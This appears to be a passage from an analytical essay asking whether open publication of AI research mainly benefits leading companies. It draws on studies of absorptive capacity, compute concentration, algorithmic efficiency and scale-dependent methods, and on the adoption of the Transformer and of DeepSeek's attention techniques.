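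More university papers had little effect on established companies' own research and patenting, but a larger supply of trained researchers had a large effect. When the number of relevant dissertations rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a quantity varies), companies filed about 53% more patents, published about 22% more papers, and made higher profits.

University inventions had the opposite effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in them cut corporate patents by about 51% and corporate papers by about 33%, and also reduced profits. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues think this is because start-ups turn university inventions into competing products.

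These results count against a simple version of premise 3. If large companies benefited most from open papers, one might expect them to act differently when more appear. Newcomers also seem to have gained from university inventions at the expense of established firms, but this is not evidence about open publication, because a patent restricts who may use an invention.

The results are easier to reconcile with premise 1. A new employee fresh from a five-year PhD brings knowledge of much published science, and companies have to pay to hire such people. Companies at the technological frontier also seemed to gain more from the supply of PhDs, and to react less to university inventions, than companies behind it. The leaders' advantage may therefore come from hiring people who can use the papers.

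A company can also gain from a paper without changing how much it patents or publishes, for instance by reaching the same result six months sooner. The study would miss this gain unless it showed up in profits.

In medicine, published science seems to reach companies. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found that university papers encouraged corporate innovation somewhat in the life sciences. They cite a 2019 study of grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which found that an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.3 more patents by private companies. The benefits of public research can also spread well beyond those who receive the money. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues cite Myers and Lanahan, who found that for every patent produced by recipients of Department of Energy grants, people without grants produced three more.

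AI may be another exception. Large companies in most industries have withdrawn from basic research, but Arora, Belenzon and colleagues note that companies' share of papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading AI conference, rose from 10% in 2004 to 30% in 2016. If Cohen and Levinthal were right that doing research helps a firm use other people's research, leading AI companies probably get more from university papers than the average manufacturer.

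### Which readers gain

Surveys can cover companies that use published research without citing it. In *Managing Knowledge Spillovers*, Escribano, Fosfuri and Tribo (2005) used two rounds of a government survey to study 2,265 Spanish companies that spent money on innovation. In 2000 the companies rated how useful they found seven outside sources, including competitors, universities and specialist journals. Escribano and his co-authors scored each company's absorptive capacity by whether it had a permanent research department, whether it trained its research staff, how many patents it held, and what share of its employees were scientists and researchers.

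By 2002, companies with higher scores had gained more from outside knowledge. An otherwise typical company had a 19.0% chance of introducing a new product or process if its absorptive capacity was at the median, and a 22.6% chance if it was at the 75th percentile. The difference supports premise 1, but it is modest and far smaller than the eightfold gap in γ between the two invented firms.

The measure may be biased, because a company with good scientists notices more useful research and may rate outside sources more highly for that reason alone. The results held up when Escribano and colleagues tried to correct for this. They also found that absorptive capacity mattered more in fast-changing sectors and in sectors with strong legal protection for inventions. AI is changing fast, but its developers often rely on secrecy instead of patents, so it is hard to say whether the Spanish figure is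 too high or too low for them.

A company's size seems to matter less than its expertise. In *Knowledge spillover of innovation*, Audretsch and Belitski (2026) studied 27,685 UK companies between 2005 and 2015, covering both active collaboration, such as with suppliers and universities, and passive sources, such as publications and conferences. Small companies benefited as much as larger ones. Age mattered more, but how start-ups compared with established companies depended on the source of the knowledge, how intensively they used it, and whether the aim was a new product or a new market.

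Companies of every kind had diminishing returns from published research, which counts against the idea that openness mostly helps the leading companies. A large laboratory that already follows everything in its field will probably gain less from another hundred papers than a start-up gains from its first hundred.

However, Audretsch and Belitski measured innovation as a yes or no, so a company that makes £1 billion from a new product counts the same as one that makes £10,000. The dataset also averages only about 1.3 observations per company (35,223 in total), so most of the evidence comes from comparing different companies rather than tracking the same ones over time. The finding about size doesn't conflict with the Spanish one about absorptive capacity, because a small company can be full of experts.

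Open-source software may be the closest comparison for published AI code, since anyone can download it for free. Nagle (2019), in *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity*, found that using it made companies more productive only if they had a set of complementary capabilities. Well-run companies might be more likely to use free software, so Nagle (2016), in a working paper, used data on management quality as one of several checks on whether the software caused the gains.

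This is good evidence for premise 1 but much weaker evidence for premise 3. If thousands of companies have the necessary capabilities, thousands gain. ITWeb, a technology news site, reported Nagle's estimate that a 1% increase in the use of free software can add $100,000 to profits. Nagle pointed out that this is a huge amount for a small firm but may hardly matter to a large one.

Some companies pay their staff to write open-source software that competitors can use. Nagle (2018) argued that these companies learn from the feedback of more experienced users and so get more value out of the software. Cohen and Levinthal had said much the same about research, and this kind of learning gives companies that aren't in the lead a reason to publish research as well as read it.

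### How far this carries over to AI

AI developers work much faster than the companies in these studies. On average, outside research took more than eight years to feed back into the publisher's patents, even by the shortest indirect route. An AI company would have retired its model years before academic improvements to the method came back to it at that pace. But the delay may be shorter in a fast-moving field. Superconductor researchers needed only weeks to build on IBM's discovery, and AI researchers can start from published code. It matters to the publisher whether outsiders' improvements arrive before competitors use the same paper to catch up.

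Secrecy is a bigger problem for the evidence. A developer can read about a better training method and use it without telling anyone or filing a patent. Patent records would then miss the use of published research by the companies in premise 3. They also miss students who use the method in a thesis and start-ups that can't afford a patent lawyer. It is unclear which gap is larger, so patent data could overstate or understate how much the companies in premise 3 gain from AI papers compared with everyone else.

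Shvadron's main results also leave out conference papers, which are a major outlet for AI research. His method depends on people leafing through printed journals, so it would be hard to repeat with papers that readers find through search engines or social media.

The Spanish, UK and open-source studies avoid some of these problems because they don't rely on patents to show who used outside knowledge. Nagle's work is probably the most applicable to AI, since downloading a program is much like downloading code for an AI model. But most programs run on computers that a company already owns, whereas a published method for training large models may need thousands of specialised chips.

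## Computing power and the gains from published algorithms

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips from companies like these, so a developer can build frontier models without owning a data centre. The ownership figures are therefore weaker support than they appear for premise 2, that a few firms hold most of what it takes to use published research.

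Computing power looks less concentrated when counted by who uses the chips. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, that would have the same speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a likely range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That was 10–15% of all the AI compute then running, according to a more tentative analysis, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic probably had over a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's total, but much of it was used to serve cloud customers or to select which ads and posts to show people. Together, the AI labs of these five companies probably used less than half of the total.

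OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have a much larger share of the world's compute. If they started with 20% between them and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this only as a naive illustration, but both companies grew faster than the industry in 2025.

Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anyone can rent chips, but few organisations can afford to spend this much, which is the main reason Premise 2 holds for compute. These figures don't show whether those organisations also gain the most from published algorithms.

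### Cheaper training has two effects

Pilz and colleagues model what happens as training gets cheaper. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training compute. It improves when chips get faster for their price and when algorithms need fewer calculations. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of that. Publication matters only for the gains from algorithms, since a better chip helps whoever buys it.

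An efficiency improvement shifts the whole curve of performance against spending and has two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues consider three groups: large investors who try to advance the frontier, companies that spend a lot without trying to lead, and people with little compute, such as academics. Suppose they spend $100 million, $10 million and $100,000 respectively on a training run, a new capability would cost $200 million to reach today, and efficiency doubles every year. The large investor gets the capability after one year. The company spending $10 million needs a 20-fold improvement and gets it in the fifth year. The academics need a 2,000-fold improvement, which takes 11 years. By then, the large investor's $100 million buys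 what would cost about $205 billion today.

In this example, everyone's budget goes 2,000 times further, but the large investor is still 10 times ahead of the company and 1,000 times ahead of the academics. The value of that lead depends on what the extra performance can do.

- Some abilities appear quite suddenly as models improve, such as adding three-digit numbers. When a new ability has commercial value, the large investor may have the market to itself until others catch up. In the example this lasts about four years.
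- Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so there was little left to gain. If nothing beyond the new capability were useful, the academics would have drawn level with the large investor by year 11. The large investor might still keep its customers, for instance by building its model into products they already use.
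- In some markets a small advantage is worth a lot. A trading firm profits from being slightly faster than its rivals, and a lawyer needs only the better argument. The large investor can go on winning there even when the difference in performance is tiny.

Pilz and colleagues assume in their model that all three groups have equal access to every efficiency improvement. This is roughly true of published algorithms and chips on sale to everyone, but not of trade secrets. They acknowledge that large investors employ many talented researchers and may keep some advances to themselves, which would widen the gap.

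Suppose the large investor discovers the method behind one of the yearly doublings. If it keeps the method secret, its lead over the mid-sized company grows from 10-fold to 20-fold. Publishing would double what everybody else can do without giving the large investor anything new, so the lead would return to 10-fold. But if the academics discover the method and publish it, everyone gets the doubling and the lead stays at 10-fold. The large investor then saves the most money, because it spends the most on compute.

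The same algorithm can help the strongest developer the most or the least, depending on who found it. Secrecy is also common. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the most informative evidence because Anthropic removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

### How long smaller developers have to wait

If all developers share the same algorithms, it is easy to work out how long a smaller one must wait before it can train a model as good as the leader's current one. If it has K times less compute and algorithmic efficiency improves g-fold each year, the wait in years is

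log K / log g.

If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a developer with 36 times less compute than another must wait two years to match what the other can do now, because two sixfold improvements multiply to 36.

Estimates of the real rate vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that language models' training efficiency improved 2.83-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, added up the contributions of individual inventions and got about 2.1-fold a year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains. The table shows the wait at each of these rates.

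| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait with 36 times less compute | Wait with 1,000 times less compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 4.8 years | 9.3 years |
| 2.83-fold | 3.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 6-fold | 2.0 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1.6 years | 3.0 years |

Faster progress in open algorithms can greatly shorten the smaller developer's wait, even though the gap in compute stays the same. Without new algorithms, the smaller developer could only wait for cheaper chips. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the performance of machine learning chips at a given price doubles about every two years. At that rate, closing a 36-fold gap takes more than ten years.

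The leader's computing power also grows. OpenAI's total compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If the leader's training runs grew that fast and the smaller developer's budget stayed the same, the 36-fold gap would be 144-fold a year later. With sixfold yearly gains in efficiency, the smaller developer's models would keep getting better, but the wait to match the leader's latest model would rise from 2 years to 2.8 after one year and 3.5 after two.

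These waits are much longer than the lag of open-weight models, which trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At sixfold yearly progress, a developer with a little over half the leader's compute would be expected to trail by four months. The makers of the best open models may have had about that much compute, or they may have caught up in ways the formula leaves out, such as training on the leader's outputs.

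### Some algorithms work better at scale

The formula also assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption for the inventions behind modern language models.

Researchers trained small models and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the model after each batch of text. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Most changes saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the move from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so some of the changes must overlap in what they do.

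The inventions that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a total improvement far short of the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Adding generous estimates for better data and other untested inventions raised the total only to about 76-fold. Gundlach and colleagues therefore looked for inventions that save more computing power as training runs get bigger, and found two.

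Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and nearly all large language models now use it. To reach a fairly easy loss target, the older LSTM architecture needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a stricter target, which takes more compute, it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to 2023 compute levels gives a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency from switching to early Transformers.

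The other was a better way to divide compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it reads. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into bigger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that size and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels of compute, and more for bigger runs.

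Multiplying this by a factor of 2.6 for everything else gives a total of about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that needed explaining. Better data might account for some of the difference, or the older estimate may be too high.

The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The fitted curves start at 10^16 operations, and the 2023 figures assume that they continue unchanged to 1.3 × 10^22, over a million times more compute. Nobody has tuned large LSTMs as thoroughly as Transformers, which may explain some of the LSTM's disadvantage. Still, the two changes accounted for most of the reconstructed gains even when the researchers varied the difference between the two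 curves' slopes by 25% in either direction.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached a similar view of the Transformer by a different method. They estimated a 20- to 50-fold saving in the computing power used in training, based on figures in the original 2017 paper, which compared Transformers with other translation systems. They also class mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as working best at scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted that method as a constant twofold saving at every scale, so they may have understated how much of the progress depends on scale.

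### What scale does to the leader's advantage

Suppose a new algorithm's saving grows as compute to the power 0.2. A firm with 100 times the compute then gets about 2.5 times the saving (100^0.2). If the algorithm lets a small firm do 4 times as much with its compute, it lets the large firm do 10 times as much. The large firm's effective advantage grows from 100-fold to 250-fold.

This supports premise 3 in its strongest form. The large firm gains more than the small firm in both absolute and relative terms, even though both read the same paper and understood it equally well. But it again matters who made the discovery. If the large firm had found the algorithm, keeping it secret would have given it a 1,000-fold advantage, and publishing it would have reduced that to 250-fold.

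The power of 0.2 isn't extreme, since estimates by Gundlach and colleagues imply an average of about 0.36. They put total algorithmic progress at around 20-fold for someone using 10^16 operations and 3,360-fold for someone using 1.3 × 10^22. At a power of 0.36, 100 times the compute would bring more than five times the saving. The 20-fold gain is also less than the roughly 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would have brought in chips over ten years, so people training very small models may have gained more from cheaper chips than from a decade of published algorithms.

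However, this total covers many inventions, and the gains from most of those Gundlach and colleagues tested showed little sign of depending on scale. A typical paper on a better optimiser or activation function seems to save large and small developers about the same share of their compute. The rare exceptions include the Transformer, which alone accounts for most of the reconstructed progress. Premise 3 therefore fits a few very important papers much better than it fits the rest.

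The past advantage may also be a poor guide to the effect of the next paper. A series of ever-larger Transformers with mixture-of-experts gets about 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold. Small developers already use Transformers, so their benefit from a new method depends on how much it improves on the models they have now.

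Davidson makes the related point that companies' measurements of progress can overstate how much new algorithms help at lower levels of compute. Suppose a company's 2026 model used 3 × 10^25 operations, and matching it with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26. The improvement looks more than threefold. But if the company compared both sets of methods at its 2025 level of compute, it might find only a 2.5-fold improvement. These numbers are invented, and Davidson thinks the real distortion is small over a single year. Still, a small developer whose budget isn't growing should expect smaller gains from new algorithms than the leading companies report.

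Scale also affects who can tell a good paper from a bad one. Sanderson and colleagues found that several scale-dependent methods made small models perform worse and matched the standard approach only as the models got bigger. A university group that tested such a method on its own machines would reasonably give up on it, while a company that could afford a larger test might discover that it works. In the 1989 model's terms, the company has a higher γ partly because it has more chips, so compute is more than a complementary asset.

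### Why the lead may matter less over time

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that models with small budgets will eventually come close to the best ones, because each doubling of compute reduces a model's loss by less than the one before. Even a very large advantage in compute would therefore end up making little difference.

In scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the part of a Transformer's loss that training can remove fell roughly as compute to the power −0.093. If that part is 1.00 for a small firm, it is 0.65 for a firm with 100 times the compute, a difference of 0.35. If better algorithms then make both firms' compute 1,000 times as effective, the small firm's figure falls to 0.53 and the large firm's to 0.34, so the difference almost halves. After another thousandfold improvement, the figures are 0.28 and 0.18.

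Even the scale-dependent algorithm from the earlier example adds only slightly to the large firm's lead in predicting text. It gives the large firm 2.5 times the small firm's saving in compute, which raises the large firm's effective advantage from 100-fold to 250-fold. Its removable loss is then 40% lower than the small firm's, instead of 35% lower.

The argument is weaker if small differences in loss matter a lot. A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 steps can finish jobs that a model making one in 100 cannot, and in trading or cyberattacks the better model may win nearly every time. Convergence in loss would help smaller developers least in two cases from Pilz and colleagues' model, performance thresholds and zero-sum markets.

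Loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models useful, so two models can converge in loss and still differ in ability. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and gets feedback. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's o3 model but scored 12 points lower.

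It isn't yet clear who gains most from reinforcement learning. The methods may work better at scale, like the Transformer, or they may take little compute to copy. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. But these models need more compute to run, which is a disadvantage for anyone short of chips.

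### If algorithms matter more than compute

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

A rough calculation shows how both statements can be true. If an H100 runs at 40% of its top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $140 million, which many large companies and most governments could pay. Anthropic was spending about 70 times as much on compute and infrastructure every quarter. Much of that goes to serving customers, and some of the rest pays for experiments to find out which methods work.

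Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes these experiments with a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

A lab with 100 times the compute for experiments makes about eight times as much progress as a lab with equally good researchers, according to a formula that is a guess at how compute and researchers combine. Still, it seems right that researchers without chips can't find out which of their ideas work.

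Publishing a result saves readers from repeating the experiments behind it. Suppose a company runs 500 experiments and finds one change that makes training twice as efficient. A small lab that reads about it needs to run only the version that worked. The more compute the discovery took, the more the small lab saves, as long as the final method doesn't need a huge training run. This is the opposite of what premise 3 implies.

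Small groups without large budgets can also produce algorithms that large companies want. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute went into developing each of 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. By his estimate, researchers could have developed about half of them with only eight H100s. Sanderson and colleagues likewise found that several methods that work at any scale gave their small models a combined 3.5-fold gain in efficiency. When small groups publish such algorithms, they give the leading companies methods those companies might not otherwise have had. This is the case that best fits premise 3.

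Bostrom argued in 2017 that if everyone had the same algorithms, hardware would determine who led. He also made a claim that seems to conflict with this, that openness removes one of the advantages of being a large lab. A large lab that keeps its findings private can use each one in more projects and has more findings to combine. When everyone publishes, a small group can use the same findings.

The claims are consistent when knowledge and chips are counted separately. Suppose one large lab makes 90 useful findings a year and ten small labs make one each. If they all publish instead of keeping their findings secret, every lab has 100, so the large lab gains 10 findings and each small lab gains 99. The labs then differ only in hardware, so hardware decides the outcome. The hardware gap is as big as before, but the large lab's overall lead is smaller than it was under secrecy.

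That conclusion depends on the large lab publishing too. If only the small labs publish, the large lab has 100 findings and each small lab has 10. The small labs are still better off than under complete secrecy, and their disadvantage shrinks from 90-fold to 10-fold, but the large lab benefits from everyone's work without sharing its own. Anthropic's redactions suggest that frontier AI research today is closer to this case than to full openness.

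Kaplan's figures also affect the risks of publishing. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Plan A, a proposed international agreement under which developers would make their algorithmic advances public. The reasoning was that inspectors could monitor every chip cluster large enough to use those advances. If frontier models take fewer than 10^26 operations, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, and open algorithms would help their owners too.

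In reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement covered most Claude models, but not necessarily the largest. Nesov guessed that the methods Anthropic developed in 2026 cut the compute needed for the same result to about a third. If Claude Fable 5.0, one of the company's strongest models, took 3 × 10^26 operations, matching it with those methods would still take about 10^26.

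## Who has taken up published AI capability research

Google researchers published the Transformer in June 2017, and anyone could use it. OpenAI, then an 18-month-old non-profit, became the company famous for its Transformers. Few readers of the paper had as many chips, specialists and customers as Google, so if premise 3 were a reliable guide, Google or some equally rich company should have gained most from it.

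### What OpenAI needed besides the paper

OpenAI was unusually well prepared to use the paper. In April 2017, Alec Radford and two colleagues there had described an LSTM trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The model learned to distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, even though the reviews weren't labelled that way in training. The team therefore already suspected that a model could learn useful skills just by predicting text, and the Transformer gave them a better model to test this with. Google had tested the design mainly on translation, so a reader without OpenAI's background might have seen only a better translation system.

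In June 2018, OpenAI released GPT-1, which used Google's Transformer. None of the Transformer's inventors had joined OpenAI by then, so OpenAI probably learned the method from Google's paper and code. GPT-1's main training run took a month on eight graphics chips, which a university could have afforded.

Later GPT models needed much more data and money than the first. GPT-2 learned from eight million web pages, and GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and built a supercomputer for it. Before launching ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI paid people to write and rate answers, using a training method that came partly from safety research. Because the Transformer saves more compute at larger scales, OpenAI could get most of the benefit only with a partner as rich as Microsoft. But Microsoft invested two years after the Transformer paper came out,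 when OpenAI already had GPT-2 to show.

Google used the Transformer too, for example in BERT, a language model it released in 2018 and added to its search engine a year later. However, Google would have had the Transformer even without publishing it. Publishing brought Google other people's improvements and also a strong new competitor. OpenAI fits Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" well because it could use the idea but hadn't discovered it. IBM and Amazon could read the same paper and had far more money, so wealth alone didn't decide who used it most successfully.

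This is only one case, and people remember it because OpenAI succeeded. Many other small groups read the Transformer paper without becoming serious rivals to Google.

### What others took from DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its V3 model in December 2024 and let anyone download the weights. A month later it did the same with R1, a reasoning model built on V3. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka writes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that V3's design gained widespread attention and adoption only after R1 came out.

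Two of DeepSeek's techniques reduce the memory and computation needed to process long texts. A Transformer produces each new word using information from the earlier ones, a process called attention, and it stores that information to avoid recomputing it. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the stored information to save memory. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) adds a small component that selects the most relevant earlier words, so the model can ignore the rest. DeepSeek tried DSA in an experimental model in September 2025 and used it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that December.

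Developers other than DeepSeek have adopted both MLA and DSA. Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, counts 138 models with public designs, of which 36 use MLA or a close variant and 14 use DSA. Other developers made 30 of the 36 and 13 of the 14. They include large Chinese companies such as Tencent and Baidu, smaller ones such as Moonshot and Zhipu, Mistral in France and Sarvam in India.

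| Model | Developer | What it took from DeepSeek | Time since DeepSeek first published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | Overall design of V3 | 6–7 months |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | DSA | 4–5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | DSA | 13 months |

Moonshot ran many experiments before choosing DeepSeek-V3's design for Kimi K2. Shaowei Liu, one of its engineers, wrote that every alternative performed worse than DeepSeek's design or at best matched it. Moonshot then adjusted four settings. Among other changes, it raised the number of "experts" (parts of the network, only some of which run at a time) from 256 to 384, and halved the number of attention heads (units that each process the earlier text separately) to keep running costs down. Liu warned readers not to copy the settings blindly, because the best choice depends on the chips.

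Zhipu had more trouble with MLA. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that it at first did worse than the company's existing attention method, lowering the score on a programming test from 38.5 to 33.5. Zhipu's engineers raised the score to 36.7 by changing how their optimiser treated each attention head. They also reduced the number of heads, because DeepSeek had chosen the original number to suit one particular Nvidia chip.

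DSA was easier to adopt. Zhipu first tested four other ways of reducing the computation attention requires on a smaller model, and all of them made it worse at finding details in long texts. It then converted GLM-5 to DSA using 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of extra training, whereas DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion. DeepSeek's paper therefore spared Zhipu the work of inventing the method and perhaps most of the work of adding it to a model, but Zhipu still needed people who could diagnose problems. In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5 was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

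These adopters also needed chips. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) says Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, and The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open source AI model* reports that it was trained on about 3,000 Nvidia H200s. If each chip cost $3 an hour to rent, three months' use would cost about $19 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI or Anthropic, but more than almost any university group could spend on a single model.

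Mistral, whose Large 3 model uses MLA, fell between struggling newcomers and the few companies with the most compute, as did Moonshot and Zhipu. The clearest beneficiaries of DeepSeek's openness were therefore companies like these, which had enough experts and chips to use its methods but good reason to save money.

American companies may also have benefited. The open models from Meta, Google, Amazon and Nvidia in Raschka's count mostly use grouped-query attention, an older way to save memory that Google researchers published in 2023. That method and its relatives appear in 96 of the 138 models. But his count can't cover Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's main models, because their designs are secret. Their developers, who matter most to premise 3, could have adopted DeepSeek's methods without outsiders knowing.

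Methods also pass from richer companies to poorer ones. Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Moonshot's K3 compresses some of its largest layers in essentially the same way as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains models, so a rival model threatens its business less than it threatens OpenAI's.

Groups with almost no money could use some of DeepSeek's work too. Within a week of R1's release, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, spent under $30 to reproduce the basic effect of its training in a small model, though only for number puzzles. Other users benefited from released model weights without reading a paper. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Much of Kimi K2.5's design came from DeepSeek.

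### Gains outside the AI laboratories

In November 2015, Google released TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, for anyone to use. Deep learning had been a rare skill, and the free software made it much easier to learn. *Engineering value* (Rock, 2022) used LinkedIn profiles from 2014 to 2017 to measure the AI skills of staff at publicly traded companies other than Google, then checked how the companies' market values changed after the release.

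In Rock's main comparison, companies with 1% more AI skills gained about $11 million more in market value after the release. The size of this effect is quite uncertain. For 100% more skills, the estimate is $1.12 billion with a standard error of $438 million, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about $260 million to nearly $2 billion.

The companies' productivity didn't rise at the same time. Rock's explanation is that investors expected AI specialists to become easier to hire. A company that already had suitable data and half-finished AI projects could then get more out of them, which made them more valuable. Some of its gain may have come at the expense of existing specialists, whose skills had become less scarce.

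This is the strongest statistical support for premise 3 from AI itself, and it fits Teece's theory closely. Another possible explanation is that investors became more excited about AI in those years. Rock tried to account for this by controlling for recent changes in market value, and he found no similar jump for several other technical skills. However, his data cover only publicly traded companies, and free software might have mattered even more to a private start-up that could never have written its own.

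Companies outside the technology industry also use AI research. In *AI-Absorbing Innovation*, Morse and Nain (2026) looked for US patents outside information technology that cite AI patents. One of their examples is a microsurgery device that shows surgeons magnified views of the area they are working on and builds on earlier work in facial recognition. In the last two years of their data, about 10% of the patents that US firms obtained outside information technology cited AI patents.

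Companies with more of these AI-citing patents grew faster. A one-standard-deviation increase in these patents was associated with 0.23% more employment a year over five years, and sales and profits rose too. The effect is small but covers a wide range of industries.

Morse and Nain also found large differences between countries. US firms' share of these patents exceeded European firms' by about 50 percentage points, up from about 40 in the 1990s, even though the American lead in other industries' patents had roughly halved. So many kinds of company can benefit from AI research, but the benefits may be spread unevenly. However, the study tracks knowledge from patents, whose owners can charge for their use or refuse permission, so knowledge in free papers might spread more widely.

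*The network advantage* (Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 Chinese regions between 2006 and 2020. Regions whose researchers wrote AI papers with colleagues in strongly patenting regions went on to file more AI patents. This benefit rose with the share of local high-tech R&D done by Chinese private companies, but not with the share done by state-owned or foreign ones.

Barabuffi and colleagues argue that private companies have more reason to turn outside science into products, because they face more competition and keep the profits. If so, absorptive capacity depends on incentives as well as on skill and money, and some well-funded organisations will gain little from open research. The estimated sizes of the effects are less reliable. Taken literally, their formula gives a positive spillover only where private companies do more than about half of high-tech R&D, and a negative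 one in a typical region, which is hard to reconcile with the positive effect they find for the regions as a whole. The study also measures joint work, in which people meet and talk, so it may overstate what a region would gain from reading papers alone.

### Followers catch up, but customers stay with the leaders

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind the frontier, but that gap may since have narrowed. DeepLearning.AI's article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes Kimi K3, released in July 2026, as the closest an open model had come to the state of the art since Meta's Llama 3 in 2024.

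In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood reports that Nagle and his co-author Daniel Yue found a similar lag using a different method. They compared the scores of open and closed models in 2025. Open models averaged about 90% of closed models' performance and usually closed the gap within 13 weeks of a closed model's release, down from 27 weeks a year before.

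Nagle and Yue also found that from May to September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Their share of revenue was higher, at nearly 96%, because they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models.

OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's spending on running AI models, and it attracts people who like to switch between models, so closed models may have an even higher share of the rest. But OpenRouter can't count people who download a model and run it on their own machines. Usage may also have changed since September 2025.

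Nagle thinks many customers pay too much out of habit or because they wrongly believe that an open model would expose their data. He also accepts that switching can be expensive for a company that has built its software around one model. Some customers need the best model available, so they won't switch to a rival that is always three months behind.

Published research may therefore spread capability more than profit. A hospital or a small software company can get a strong model for an eighth of the price, which is a large public gain. The leading developers still collect most of the money, which they can spend on more chips. Other companies' reasons for giving away their weights, despite earning so little from them, depend on what else they sell.

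### Other ways for knowledge to leave a company

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. All eight inventors of the Transformer eventually left Google. Aidan Gomez co-founded the AI company Cohere in 2019, and Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI in 2021. So Google could not have kept the design to itself forever, although secrecy might well have delayed GPT-1.

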